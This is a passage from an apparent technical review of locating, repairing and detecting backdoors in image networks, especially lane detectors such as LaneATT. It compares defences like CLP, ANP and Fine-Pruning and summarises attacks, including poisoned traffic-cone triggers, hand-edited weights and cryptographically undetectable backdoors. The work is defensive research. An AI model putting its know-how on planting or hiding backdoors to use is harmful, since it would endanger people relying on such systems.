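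| SLICER | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 41 minutes |
| deepmufl | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 6.3 hours |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 12 minutes |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10 seconds |
| Random choice | below 1 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | | |

CLP ranks first on average only because of its results on the narrow sets. It ties with ANP on the small sets and falls well behind on larger ones. This is expected of a method that looks for extreme weights, since no single neuron needs them when the backdoor is spread across a hundred. ANP's score hardly depends on the size of the set, so it would be the safer choice for a developer who doesn't know how many neurons are infected.

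Xiao and colleagues describe deepmufl, a software-testing method, as increasingly effective on larger sets, but random guessing also scores higher as the sets grow, and deepmufl never beats it by more than four points. On the large sets, even CLP's 18.8% is less than twice the random score.

Xiao and colleagues restricted Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse to neurons in the second-to-last layer, which limited their scores. In VGG-13, this is the last of ten convolutional layers and contains 17% of the neurons. If all infected neurons mattered equally, a method that found every one in that layer and made no mistakes would still score only about 17%. Neural Cleanse's 21% on narrow sets in VGG-13 is therefore a good result for the one layer it examined. The restriction does not explain Fine-Pruning's 2.1% on the large sets in VGG-13, because random choices within the same layer would have scored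 about 3%.

The methods' running times matter less than their accuracy. Six hours of computing is very little in the development of a vehicle, and the two most accurate methods are also among the faster ones.

### Differences between designs and attacks

Localization was harder in the two ResNet designs than in the two VGG designs. Xiao and colleagues put the difference at a factor of 2.21 and suspect that the cause is skip connections, which let signals bypass some layers and may make infected neurons less conspicuous. The factor seems to be the average of six ratios, one for each method, and Neural Cleanse's ratio of more than 5 raises it. The gap is much smaller for the two methods that work reasonably well. CLP averaged 44% on VGG and 40% on ResNet, and ANP averaged 41% and 31%. The ResNet figures are more relevant to LaneATT, which is built on a ResNet.

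The type of attack makes a larger difference. Xiao and colleagues infected another 94 VGG-13 networks using three attacks with less conspicuous triggers. They report that the relative order of the methods stayed the same, but this is true only of the narrow sets. On small sets, CLP's score fell to 21%, 3% and 7% for the three attacks. On large sets it was 8%, 14% and 4%, roughly equal to random choice or worse. For one of the attacks, SIG, which leaves the labels of the poisoned images correct, CLP scored lower on the large sets than deepmufl and even Fine-Pruning. ANP did better, scoring 19% to 44% on the large sets.

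SRA reversed some of the results. On narrow sets in ResNet-18, SLICER scored 30 points higher against SRA than against BadNets, probably because SRA disconnects the planted neurons from ordinary classification, so they contribute almost nothing to clean outputs. ANP scored 22 points lower on average. Editing the weights can thus leave different traces from poisoning the data, so a developer who suspects a supplier of pre-trained weights may need a different method from one who suspects an annotation firm.

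### Repair with the neurons each method named

Xiao and colleagues then repaired the networks by either pruning the neurons that a method had flagged or fine-tuning only those neurons on 5% of the clean training data. Averaged over the six methods, pruning lowered the ASR by 40 points and clean accuracy by 15, while fine-tuning lowered them by 41 and 10 points. They also made both repairs using the true list of infected neurons, to show what perfect localization would achieve.

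The table gives the results on CIFAR-10, averaged over the four designs. In each cell, the first number is the drop in ASR and the second is the drop in clean accuracy, both in percentage points. A negative second number means clean accuracy rose.

| Neurons repaired | Repair | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True list | Pruning | 95 / 0 | 84 / 13 | 91 / 24 | 95 / 46 |
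| True list | Fine-tuning | 93 / −1 | 95 / −1 | 95 / −1 | 90 / −2 |
| CLP's choice | Pruning | 95 / 0 | 79 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 27 / 54 |
| CLP's choice | Fine-tuning | 93 / −1 | 93 / −1 | 92 / −1 | 83 / −2 |
| ANP's choice | Pruning | 80 / 9 | 93 / 5 | 89 / 15 | 78 / 35 |
| ANP's choice | Fine-tuning | 74 / 3 | 93 / −1 | 94 / −2 | 81 / −3 |

The first row is the most important result for anyone hoping to remove a backdoor by pruning. Even with a perfect list of the planted neurons, pruning a large set reduced clean accuracy by 46 points on average, and by 51 points in the two ResNets. The infected VGG-16 networks with large sets classified only 59% of clean images correctly before the repair. Pruning removed the backdoor but lowered that figure to about 16%, when guessing among ten classes would get 10% right.

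The planted neurons evidently also help the network process clean images. Xiao and colleagues chose some sets from the top of the ranking, where the neurons matter most for clean images, and three of the four attacks leave the planted neurons connected to the rest of the network. Fine-tuning them avoids the loss because it changes what they respond to without removing them.

This suggests another explanation for why the pruned lane detectors' clean accuracy collapsed before the backdoor did. Even pruning exactly the neurons responsible for the backdoor might have done much the same damage.

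Xiao and colleagues conclude that accurate localization improves repair. The broad pattern supports this, since fine-tuning the neurons selected by Fine-Pruning or Neural Cleanse lowered the ASR by only 2 and 4 points on average, but the relation is loose. On the small sets, pruning the neurons ANP selected weakened the backdoor more than pruning the true list did, and reduced clean accuracy less, although ANP's WJI there was only 39%. ANP looks for neurons the network can do without, which are not necessarily the infected ones. On the large sets, CLP's WJI was 19%, but fine-tuning the neurons it selected lowered the ASR by 83 points, nearly as much as fine-tuning the true list. Disrupting part of the planted set seems to be enough. It is hard to judge how much the choice of neurons matters without a control that fine-tunes the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The choice does appear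 to make some difference, since SLICER had a similar WJI, 17%, but fine-tuning its selection lowered the ASR by only 47 points.

Conversely, a repair can appear to succeed while most of the infected neurons remain. In VGG-13 with narrow sets, pruning the neurons that Neural Cleanse flagged in the second-to-last layer lowered the ASR by 85 points, but fine-tuning them lowered it by less than 2. Pruning blocked the signal near the end of the network but left the infected neurons in the earlier layers. Anyone who later reused those layers, for instance as the feature extractor of a lane detector, would also reuse the infected neurons. ASR alone would not have revealed this, which is probably the best argument for measuring localization separately.

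### Knowing how many neurons to look for

Xiao and colleagues had each of the four methods that searched the whole network select as many neurons in each layer as were actually infected. This makes the comparison fair, because no method can score higher just by using a better cut-off. But a developer with a suspect network doesn't know how many neurons in each layer are infected.

The effect on the score can be large. Suppose a VGG-13 network has 15 infected neurons, a typical narrow set, and a cautious developer names the most suspicious 5%, or 147 neurons. Even if those include all 15, the WJI is 15/147, or 10%. CLP's 82% on narrow sets therefore measures how well it ranks neurons, and a developer should expect a lower score in practice. CLP's threshold was already hard to set without knowing the trigger, and the test leaves out that difficulty.

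Every network in the test was also infected. Given the same instructions, the methods would select just as many neurons in a clean network, so a high WJI is no evidence that a method can distinguish infected networks from clean ones.

### Whether the true list is true

The main evidence for the list comes from masking. Across the three datasets, masking the planted neurons lowered the ASR by an average of 89 points and clean accuracy by 10. Xiao and colleagues also used a separate method to trace the neurons most critical to the backdoor's output, and 90% of these were among the neurons they had modified.

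However, masking all the other neurons also largely disables the backdoor. On the traffic-sign networks infected through poisoning, it lowered the attack success rate by 71 points and clean accuracy by 91 points. Xiao and colleagues reply that this switches off more than 80% of the network, which then can't recognize anything. They compare it to changing unrelated lines in a computer program, which can hide a fault.

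The reply is reasonable, but a better control would have been to mask an equal number of the other neurons, chosen at random, which would leave most of the network working. A stronger argument for the list is that, apart from the final layer, the neurons outside the planted set have exactly the weights they had before the attack, so they cannot have learned the backdoor.

Unaltered neurons can still take part in the backdoor. A planted neuron in the eighth layer receives its input from the seventh, where most neurons are unaltered. Some of these may respond to the trigger's edges or colours, as they would in any image. If a method names one of them, it counts as a mistake under the WJI, even if pruning that neuron would weaken the backdoor. The list also omits the final classification layer, which the poisoning attacks retrain. It therefore records neurons that Xiao and colleagues allowed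 to change, which is close to where the backdoor is but not an exact match.

### Confined and ordinary backdoors

An attacker who poisons a dataset can't control which neurons learn the trigger. A backdoor that someone has forced into 5% of the neurons might be easier or harder to find than one that could form anywhere in the network. If the two kinds differ much, the scores provide little evidence about the lane detectors in the published attacks, whose developers trained the whole network on poisoned images.

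Xiao and colleagues reply that their confined backdoors behave like ordinary ones, with an ASR within 0.6 points of that of fully poisoned networks and clean accuracy about 2 points lower. In a VGG-13 network infected with BadNets, full and confined poisoning produced similar relative changes in neurons' activations and weights, averaging 1.22 and 1.20 respectively. The ranking of methods in their repair tests also agrees with earlier results on fully poisoned networks. They also see no workable alternative. TrojAI, a collection of clean and infected networks from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, contains fully poisoned networks, but full poisoning may alter every neuron, so nobody can say which neurons should be listed as part of the backdoor.

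The first two replies are weak. Similar behaviour doesn't show where the backdoor is, since a network can produce the same outputs with the backdoor in five neurons or five hundred. Similar averages don't show it either, because a few large changes and many small ones can have the same average, and the comparison covers only one attack on one design. The behaviour also isn't similar for the large sets. On CIFAR-10, those networks have a clean accuracy of 59% to 72%, which no developer would accept, compared with about 90% for clean networks.

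The remark about TrojAI is the most persuasive reply, but it also supports part of the objection. If ordinary poisoning may spread a backdoor over the whole network, a backdoor confined to a few neurons is a simplified version. It is still useful, because a method that can't find 20 neurons when given their number is unlikely to do better when the number is unknown and the backdoor neurons aren't clearly separate from the rest.

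CLP becomes less effective as more neurons are planted, while ANP holds steady. Results on ordinarily poisoned classifiers support this pattern. In *BackdoorBench*, CLP generally became less effective as the share of poisoned images rose, while ANP worked relatively well at all five poisoning levels. Wu and colleagues suggest that more neurons take part in the backdoor when more images are poisoned.

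The ranking of the methods is less certain. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, poisoned 10% of the training images for six attacks, trained whole ResNet-18 networks and applied several defences. The table gives the average ASR after each defence, with clean accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | No defence | Fine-Pruning | CLP | ANP |
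|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.7% (93.7%) | 19.6% (93.5%) | 29.3% (75.7%) | 49.3% (89.9%) |
| German traffic signs | 99.0% (94.2%) | 65.4% (94.8%) | 52.0% (80.8%) | 59.4% (84.2%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 99.8% (62.2%) | 33.4% (58.5%) | 1.8% (52.6%) | 80.9% (36.9%) |

Fine-Pruning, which came last in the localization test, has the lowest remaining ASR on CIFAR-10 and the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. This may be due mostly to the 50 rounds of fine-tuning that Iwahana and colleagues ran after the pruning, as the method's inventors intended, rather than to finding the right neurons. Still, the methods' ranking in the planted networks does not hold for repair in ordinary ones. CLP's average on CIFAR-10 includes a complete failure against one attack, WaNet. The pruned network had a clean accuracy of 10% and an ASR of 100%, which means that it put practically every image into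 the attacker's class.

For ordinarily poisoned networks, Iwahana and colleagues use a different reference, the one with which Zheng and colleagues had checked CLP on a network whose trigger they knew:

TACₖ = average of [Aₖ(x with trigger) − Aₖ(x)]

over many images x. Iwahana and colleagues report that the neurons named by existing methods often agree poorly with those that have high values. That is consistent with the low WJI scores, and it comes from networks in which nobody confined the backdoor. The two references don't measure quite the same thing, however. A neuron can react strongly to a trigger without the later layers making any use of its output, so a high value shows that the neuron notices the trigger but not that the backdoor needs it.

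## The test on a lane detector, and the obstacles to localization

Nearly all the networks in BDefects4NN are image classifiers, but Xiao and colleagues also planted a backdoor in one lane detector. Their test on it seems to be the only published attempt to find neurons known to be infected in such a network. They tried one method, Fine-Pruning. It scored 4.10% on the weighted Jaccard index (WJI), which measures the overlap between the neurons a method identifies and the infected ones.

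### One infected LaneATT network

Xiao and colleagues used a LaneATT network with a ResNet-18 feature extractor. They poisoned 10% of TuSimple by adding the two traffic cones from the 2022 attack and changing the annotations. They trained the backdoor into a middle-sized set of neurons, which in their classifiers means 10% of each layer. The rotation angle between the true and predicted directions of travel averaged 0.6° on clean images and 24.8° on triggered ones.

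Han and colleagues had found almost the same angles in LaneATT networks whose backdoors they had not confined. A tenth of the neurons is therefore enough for a full-strength backdoor in a lane detector, though an ordinary backdoor may well occupy more.

Xiao and colleagues then repaired the neurons that Fine-Pruning had identified. Pruning them reduced the angle on triggered images by 8.51°, to about 16°, and fine-tuning them reduced it by 7.49°, to about 17°. An untampered LaneATT has an angle of 0.9° on images with the cones, so roughly two thirds of the error remained. If the lane lines end 400 pixels above the bottom of the image, 16° moves their far ends about 115 pixels sideways. For a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, that is 3.5 metres, or a lane's width, at a distance of 30 metres.

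The paper doesn't give the angle on clean images after either repair, so part of the improvement could come from damage to the network. Such damage occurred in the classifiers with middle-sized sets, where fine-tuning the neurons that Fine-Pruning identified lowered clean accuracy by 36 percentage points and the attack success rate (ASR) by only 1. The paper also doesn't include a comparison with randomly chosen neurons. The test covers one network, one trigger and one localization method, so it can't support a general figure for lane detectors.

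### The most that a search of one layer could score

The highest possible score may have been quite low, so a score of 4.10% isn't necessarily a complete failure. In the main experiments, Fine-Pruning searched only the second-to-last layer of each classifier. Xiao and colleagues don't say which part of LaneATT it searched. If they kept the restriction, the obvious candidate is the last convolutional layer of the feature extractor, which has 512 neurons and which Zhang and colleagues pruned. A tenth of that layer is about 51 neurons, while the whole planted set would contain about 390, a tenth of the roughly 3,900 kernels in ResNet-18's main path.

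Suppose Fine-Pruning had named exactly the 51 infected neurons in that layer, and all infected neurons mattered equally. Each would then have a weight of 1/390, and

WJI = 390 × (51/390) / 390 = 51/390 = 13%

If the planted set also included a tenth of the roughly 900 kernels in ResNet-18's shortcuts, the ceiling would be 11%. It would be higher if the last layer's contribution to the backdoor were large for its size, because a perfect answer for one layer always scores that layer's share of the total contribution.

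If Fine-Pruning searched a single layer and named 51 neurons, its score of 4.10% corresponds, with equal weights, to about 17 correct neurons. Picking 51 neurons at random from that layer would get about 5 right and score 1.2%, so Fine-Pruning would have done clearly better than chance. If it searched the whole network and named 390 neurons, random picks would score 5.3%, and 4.10% would be worse than chance. It is unclear from the published description which of these happened. Neither result would help a developer much, since even in the better case two thirds of the named neurons are harmless and more than 95% of the infected ones are missed.

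Fine-Pruning scored 2% on ResNet-18 classifiers with planted sets of the same relative size. On the same classifiers, CLP, which looks for unusually large weights, scored 27%, and ANP, which looks for neurons sensitive to weight changes, scored 39%. CLP and ANP, the two methods most likely to succeed, were not tried on the lane detector.

### Which methods need output classes

Following Han and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues test only Fine-Pruning. They explain that the other techniques are "not directly applicable" because lane detectors have no classes. Han and colleagues had made this argument only about Neural Cleanse and STRIP. The argument is correct for Neural Cleanse as published, because that method reconstructs one possible trigger for each class.

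CLP's scores do not depend on the form of the network's output, because Zheng and colleagues compute them from the weights alone. ANP needs a training loss and some correctly annotated images, and LaneATT has both. The mutation-testing tool deepmufl accepts numerical outputs, but it needs triggered images to find a backdoor.

SLICER ranks neurons by how little they contribute to the output on clean images. Xiao and colleagues normally compute the same kind of contribution to choose which neurons to infect. If they chose LaneATT's neurons this way, they already had most of what SLICER needs.

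Adapting these methods still takes some work. In a classifier, one can measure a neuron's contribution to the score of one class. LaneATT returns a probability, a length and dozens of horizontal positions for each of 1,000 anchors, so an engineer has to decide how to combine them. That takes about a day, and the test can still be done.

Lane detectors use classes, but they don't assign a single class to the whole image. A segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel, a row-wise network picks one cell in each row, and LaneATT classifies each anchor as a lane or not.

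No one seems to have published a test of CLP on a lane detector or any other network with continuous outputs, though running one on the infected LaneATT would take seconds. Several groups, however, have adapted ANP to other kinds of networks, with mostly discouraging results.

### ANP on other kinds of network

The closest comparison is gaze estimation, in which a network takes a photograph of a face and outputs the direction of gaze as two angles. In *Defending Deep Regression Models against Backdoor Attacks*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a network made of ResNet-18, which was also the feature extractor in the LaneATT test, and a single linear layer. They planted a backdoor that made the network output one chosen direction whenever the image was slightly warped, then tried several repairs. The table gives the average angles on triggered images. A successful repair should make the first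 angle large and the second small.

| Repair | Distance from the attacker's direction | Distance from the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3° | 15.9° |
| Fine-Pruning | 6.7° | 16.8° |
| ANP | 4.9° | 13.1° |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 14.0° | 4.3° |

Fine-Pruning moved the output away from the attacker's direction but no closer to the true one, so it damaged the backdoor without restoring the network. ANP did only slightly better. Ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't require finding any neurons, removed most of the error. Fine-Pruning normally includes fine-tuning after the pruning, but Du and colleagues probably left that step out, since including it should have brought the result closer to that of fine-tuning alone.

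These figures cover one attack on one dataset. A follow-up, *SecureGaze* (Du, Jia and Liu, 2025), adapts seven defences designed for classifiers, again including ANP, and reports that its method outperformed them all.

*Backdoor Attacks on Crowd Counting* (2022) describes a similar trial on a network that estimates the number of people in a picture. The attack changes this estimate by a chosen ratio. On triggered images, the measured ratio was 0.21 without a defence and 0.25 after 2,000 rounds of ANP, so the repair had almost no effect. *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* (2022) used ANP to detect infected image generators. Doubling the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was enough to make the method fail.

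ANP can run on networks that don't return classes, so the stated reason for leaving it out of the LaneATT test was wrong. Still, it might not have succeeded there. None of these trials had a list of infected neurons to compare with the ones ANP selected, so it could have selected many of the right ones and still failed to restore the output.

### A false lane has no fixed target

Du and colleagues have an explanation for these failures that would make localization much harder, if it is right. A classifier computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. A few neurons can carry a backdoor by pushing the attacker's class to the top, and whatever the other neurons add to the scores then makes no difference. A network with continuous outputs has no such final step. Its j-th output is

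yⱼ = wⱼ · h + bⱼ

where h is the list of activations in the last layer before the output, wⱼ the weights that connect them to that output, and bⱼ a constant. Every activation affects the result. Du and colleagues conclude that all the neurons in this layer drive the backdoor.

BDefects4NN assumes the opposite. Xiao and colleagues state that specific neurons are mainly responsible for a backdoor, and they cite much earlier work on classifiers in support. If Du and colleagues are right about continuous outputs, every neuron in the last layer would count as infected, and there would be nothing to localize there.

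Du and colleagues' evidence doesn't quite establish this. They measured the angle between h and wⱼ for many images, and in the infected gaze networks its variance across triggered images was only 3% to 5% of its variance across clean ones. But the attack makes the network give nearly the same output for every triggered face, and when the output hardly varies, the angle usually hardly varies either. They did not switch off neurons individually to see which ones the backdoor depended on.

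The argument also depends on the attacker wanting one fixed output. To send every face to the same direction, the network has to cancel whatever the rest of the image would have added, and this could well involve the whole layer. An attack that shifts every lane line 60 pixels sideways doesn't require any cancelling. If Δh is the change in the activations when the trigger appears, the attacker needs

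wⱼ · Δh = 60

for every horizontal position j, whatever the road looks like. A single neuron could do this in principle, provided that the trigger raises its activation by a steady amount and its weights to all the positions are about equal. Deleting a lane in LaneATT may be simpler still, since it only requires lowering the probability of the matching anchors, which is a classification. A backdoor in a lane detector might therefore be more concentrated than one in a gaze network, and the answer could differ between a shift attack and a rotation attack on the same detector. Nobody has tested this.

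A moving target makes it harder to reconstruct the trigger. Du and colleagues adapted Neural Cleanse so that it searched for the target direction as well as the trigger. They measured how well the results separated infected networks from clean ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Over four attacks the score was 0.38, and for one of them it was 0.005, which means the clean networks nearly always looked more suspicious than the infected ones.

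Their own method instead searches for a trigger that makes the output the same for every image. It separated the two groups perfectly in the same test, but it would need changes to detect a backdoor that shifts the lane, because the shifted lines still differ from one road to the next. To find that kind of backdoor, a developer would have to search over possible rules, such as a shift by an unknown distance or a rotation by an unknown angle.

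### Neurons that serve both tasks

Pruning works best when the backdoor and the ordinary task use different neurons. *Detector Collapse* (2024) reports an attack on a network that finds objects in road scenes. The researchers pruned the neurons with the lowest activation on clean images, as in Fine-Pruning, but the network's accuracy on triggered images did not recover no matter how many they removed. They suggest that the backdoor and the ordinary task share neurons, and the crowd-counting researchers drew the same conclusion from their trials. *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026) reports that pruning had almost no effect on backdoors in segmentation networks, the family that includes SCNN, and suggests that the response to the trigger may be spread over many positions and channels.

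Failed pruning is weak evidence for any of these explanations. It shows that the chosen criterion did not pick out the backdoor, but pruning would also fail if the backdoor were in a few highly active neurons or in an unpruned layer. The segmentation experiments pruned only the last layer.

The planted classifiers provide better evidence, because pruning exactly their infected neurons also lowered clean accuracy. It is uncertain how far this result applies to ordinary backdoors, since Xiao and colleagues chose the infected neurons themselves.

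An attacker who controls the training can also create the overlap. In *Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024), the attack trains the harmful and normal behaviour together in an image generator that cleans images before they reach a classifier. By the time ANP had lowered the ASR below 20%, clean accuracy had fallen below 25%, even though the defenders had the full clean dataset.

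Fine-tuning has also had inconsistent results. It worked well on gaze networks and could suppress the backdoors in segmentation networks. *BadDepth* (2025) attacked networks that estimate the distance to each point in an image, and neither five rounds of fine-tuning nor pruning 10% of the network had any effect on the attack. Zhang and colleagues and Liao and colleagues found that fine-tuning LaneATT for 50 passes through clean data weakened the backdoor slightly. The amount of fine-tuning varied so much between these experiments that it is hard to say whether a network's type of output affects how well fine-tuning works.

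### Skip connections

In a ResNet, such as the one in LaneATT, a block of layers adds its result to its own input:

output = x + F(x)

The x in this sum is the skip connection. It makes deep networks easier to train, but it also means that each output channel accumulates contributions from several blocks, so no single kernel determines what the channel contains. If a developer prunes a kernel in F, any response to the trigger that earlier blocks added to x still reaches the later layers.

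Xiao and colleagues suspect that skip connections make infected neurons harder to find, because localization scores were lower in their ResNets than in their VGG networks, which lack them. They also tested 47 networks of two other designs with skip connections, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet. CLP's localization score averaged 18% on MobileNetV2 and 31% on WideResNet, while ANP's averaged 22% and 13%. Both methods averaged more than 40% on the VGG networks.

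The pattern fits their explanation, but the designs differ in many other ways. MobileNetV2, for instance, splits each convolution into two smaller steps, which changes what a single kernel does. The infected ResNets were also weaker classifiers, with a clean accuracy of 83% for the smallest planted sets, compared with 91% for VGG. A fair test would remove only the skip connections from one design, which Xiao and colleagues did not do.

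### An unknown number of neurons, and no answer key

A developer with a suspect lane detector has to guess how many neurons are infected, which most of the methods in the classifier experiments did not have to do. A method could rank all 390 infected neurons in LaneATT above the clean ones and still get a WJI of only 50% if the developer named half or twice that number of neurons.

*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey that also tests many of the defences, reports that the scores do not form two distinct clusters and suggests that pruning may therefore not be the best strategy. Without a clear gap in the scores where the developer could draw the line, methods such as CLP use a threshold that someone has to choose.

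A developer could tune the threshold on lane detectors whose infected neurons are known, but after ordinary poisoning, the developer doesn't know which neurons are infected. These neurons are known only for the lane detector that Xiao and colleagues infected, and they confined its backdoor artificially.

Even for that network, the list may be incomplete. In the classifiers, poisoning also changed the final classification layer, which the list leaves out. If LaneATT was poisoned the same way, the layers that compare anchors and predict lane positions could have learned part of the backdoor. The paper does not report whether those layers could change during poisoning. It also does not report whether masking the planted neurons removed the false lanes, a check that every classifier in the database had to pass.

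The researchers who built the attacks could partly fill the gap. They know the trigger, so they could switch off each neuron in turn and measure how far the false lane moves back towards the true one. For LaneATT's feature extractor, this means about 4,000 short tests, which would take little computing. The results would show whether a few neurons matter far more than the rest, but they would not give a true list of the backdoor's neurons, because several neurons may be able to replace one another. None of the three attack papers reports such a test.

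### Weaknesses that nobody planted

Localization also assumes that a network has no backdoors unless someone planted one. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, looked for backdoors in 56 image and text models downloaded from public sources and, as far as anyone knows, trained normally. They defined a natural backdoor as a fixed change to the inputs that makes a model misclassify most of them, although a person would still recognize them correctly. They found 315, with at least one in every model. Existing scanners, designed for planted backdoors, found at most 65.

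A patch covering 0.9% of the picture caused one VGG-16 network to assign 94% of the 50,000 images in a standard test set to a single class. The planted trigger that Tao and colleagues show for comparison covers 4.6%. They attribute natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the network's design and how it was trained. For instance, a patch that looks like a typical feature of one class may be enough to make the network assign an image to that class.

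A natural backdoor resembles an adversarial example in that both exploit a network nobody has tampered with. But the same trigger works on most inputs, as it does with a planted backdoor. Tao and colleagues tested no lane detectors, but their definition of a natural backdoor nearly fits the white line that usually misled an untampered LaneATT in Sato and Chen's tests.

This makes the output of any localization method harder to interpret. If a method flags 50 neurons in a supplier's network, they might carry a planted backdoor, a natural one or neither. Both kinds of backdoor may be equally worth repairing for someone who only wants a safe vehicle, but someone who needs to know whether the supplier tampered with the network must tell them apart, and a list of suspicious neurons is not enough to do that. The WJI does not help either, because it counts a neuron behind a natural backdoor as a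 mistake.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker who supplies the finished weights can also design the backdoor to evade the methods meant to find it. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) edited the weights of trained classifiers directly, without poisoning any data. The backdoors succeeded at least 96% of the time and evaded many existing defences, while accuracy fell by about 3% or less. Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence is possible because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt to it, much as nobody can automatically remove every piece of malicious code from a compiled program.

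That argument is based on experience, but *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) gives a mathematical proof for some cases. Its two main results make different assumptions about what the defender can see.

An attacker can add an undetectable backdoor to any classifier if the defender can only run the network on inputs of their choice. The backdoor uses digital signatures, which let a computer check who sent a message. Only someone with the attacker's secret key can slightly change an input so that it activates the backdoor. Without the key, finding even one input on which the infected network differs from the original is as hard as forging a signature.

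If the defender can also read all the weights and the training data, the proof covers only certain simple networks, in which the first layer's weights are random and training adjusts only the later layers. The attacker chooses first-layer weights that look random but aren't. To distinguish them from truly random weights, the defender would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable.

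Both results assume that the attacker trains the network or supplies it already trained, that the cryptographic problem is hard, and that the defender has a realistic amount of computing power. A method that identified the infected neurons in every infected network, and none in a clean one, would also detect backdoors, so no efficient method of this kind can exist where the proof applies.

The second result does not extend to LaneATT, a deep convolutional network whose developer can read the weights. The proof's triggers are precisely calculated changes to the input, which would be difficult to deliver through a camera on a moving car, whereas the published attacks on lane detectors use cones and mud. The proof rules out a universal guarantee, but it doesn't explain why Fine-Pruning found so few of LaneATT's infected neurons.

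Hong and colleagues suggest a different safeguard for outsourced training, in which the contractor provides a cryptographic proof that it followed the agreed training procedure. This would expose someone who edited the weights afterwards, but it would not help against a dishonest annotation firm, because the contractor can follow the procedure exactly on images that are already poisoned.

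## 2025–2026: Detection, repair and monitoring without exact localization

A developer who can't tell which neurons are infected can still try to detect a backdoor, remove it or monitor the network while the vehicle is driving. Monitoring leaves the backdoor in place but tries to keep the steering system from acting on false lanes. Researchers often call all three "defence", although they require different information. Most detection and monitoring methods, and some removal methods, don't identify individual neurons.

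None of the newer methods seems to have been tested on a backdoored lane detector. They were tested mostly on image classifiers, and the one method built for lane detection was tested against a different kind of attack.

### Detection by searching for the trigger

*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) considers a developer who obtains a finished network for a safety-critical system. The developer can run the network but not read its weights, has only a few clean images, and must reach a decision before the system is in use. Because the developer can't locate neurons under these conditions, DeBackdoor searches for a trigger instead.

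The search starts from templates, which are broad descriptions of possible triggers, such as a patch or a pattern blended into the whole image. For a patch, it uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch and repeatedly changes a pixel, the position or the shape, keeping changes that make the patch more effective. Early on, it also accepts some changes that make it less effective, so that the search doesn't get stuck with a mediocre patch.

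The attack success rate (ASR) is a poor guide for such a search because a small improvement to the patch usually doesn't change any prediction. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoother score. For the attacker's class t and an image x′ that contains the candidate trigger, they calculate

δ(x′) = pₜ(x′) − (highest probability of any other class)

score = average of 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ(x′)))

where the average is over a small set of images and λ sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose the attacker's class has a probability of 0.30 and the leading class 0.50. If a change to the patch moves these to 0.40 and 0.45, the image still counts as a failed attack, but δ has risen from −0.20 to −0.05, which shows that the change helped.

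DeBackdoor worked with 32 clean images, and its search took about a minute per class on one graphics processor. It perfectly separated clean from infected networks among 2,000 classifiers from a public competition, except when the trigger was a patch on handwritten digits. Those patches could be large enough to redraw the digit, so they also worked on clean networks. In tests on other classifiers, DeBackdoor found between 74% and 100% of the infected networks, depending on the attack, and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the clean ones.

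ABS, an older detection method, assumes that a small subset of neurons learns the trigger. Popovic and colleagues say this assumption fails for the competition's networks, which would explain why ABS did worse there. They were interpreting ABS's score and did not examine the neurons, so their claim is not direct evidence that the backdoors were spread across many neurons.

To use DeBackdoor on a lane detector, a developer would have to replace the class probabilities with a measure of how closely the predicted lines match a false target, and repeat the search for different targets, such as left and right shifts. The threshold for flagging a model would also have to change, because Popovic and colleagues flag a classifier for some attacks when the score exceeds 95%, but DBALD's shift attack on LaneATT reached only 74% on CULane.

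The problem with the handwritten digits would probably also return. A search that can draw any patch on the road may draw a lane line, which even a clean detector will follow. The templates would have to exclude anything that resembles paint, perhaps by allowing only objects such as cones or patches of dirt. The result would be easier to interpret, but the search would miss triggers that nobody had thought of.

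### Results from the TrojAI programme

IARPA, the US intelligence research agency, ran a much larger test of detection methods in its TrojAI programme, which began in 2020. In each round, research teams submitted software to identify which previously unseen networks were infected. The early rounds used image classifiers, and later ones covered language models and other types of network, including object detectors in July 2022. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the results.

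The teams settled on two approaches, neither of which needs a list of infected neurons. Weight analysis checks a network's weights for statistical irregularities without running the network. It is fast and works best on small networks when the developer has a reference set of clean and infected networks. Trigger inversion reconstructs the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. It needs much more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the networks grew.

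Lane detectors are small compared with the networks in the later rounds, so weight analysis might suit them. A developer could train a reference set of clean and deliberately poisoned LaneATT networks. However, Reese and colleagues found that many detection tools were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. The developer would therefore have to train the reference networks the same way the supplier trained the suspect one, and may not know what settings the supplier used.

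The tools also transferred poorly between types of network. The general approach often carried over from images to text, but the teams needed a lot of work to adapt it. Object detectors resemble lane detectors more than classifiers do, because they also locate several things in an image. A tool made for boxes around cars would still need a new definition of the attacker's goal before it could search for backdoors that bend lane lines.

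Natural backdoors in clean networks caused persistent false alarms. Reese and colleagues write that the programme overcame this with statistical techniques and test patches, but elsewhere they list it as an open research problem. The false alarms sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training (training on inputs designed to mislead the network) a clean network had received. A supplier who hardens a lane detector against misleading road patches might therefore make it more likely to be falsely flagged as backdoored.

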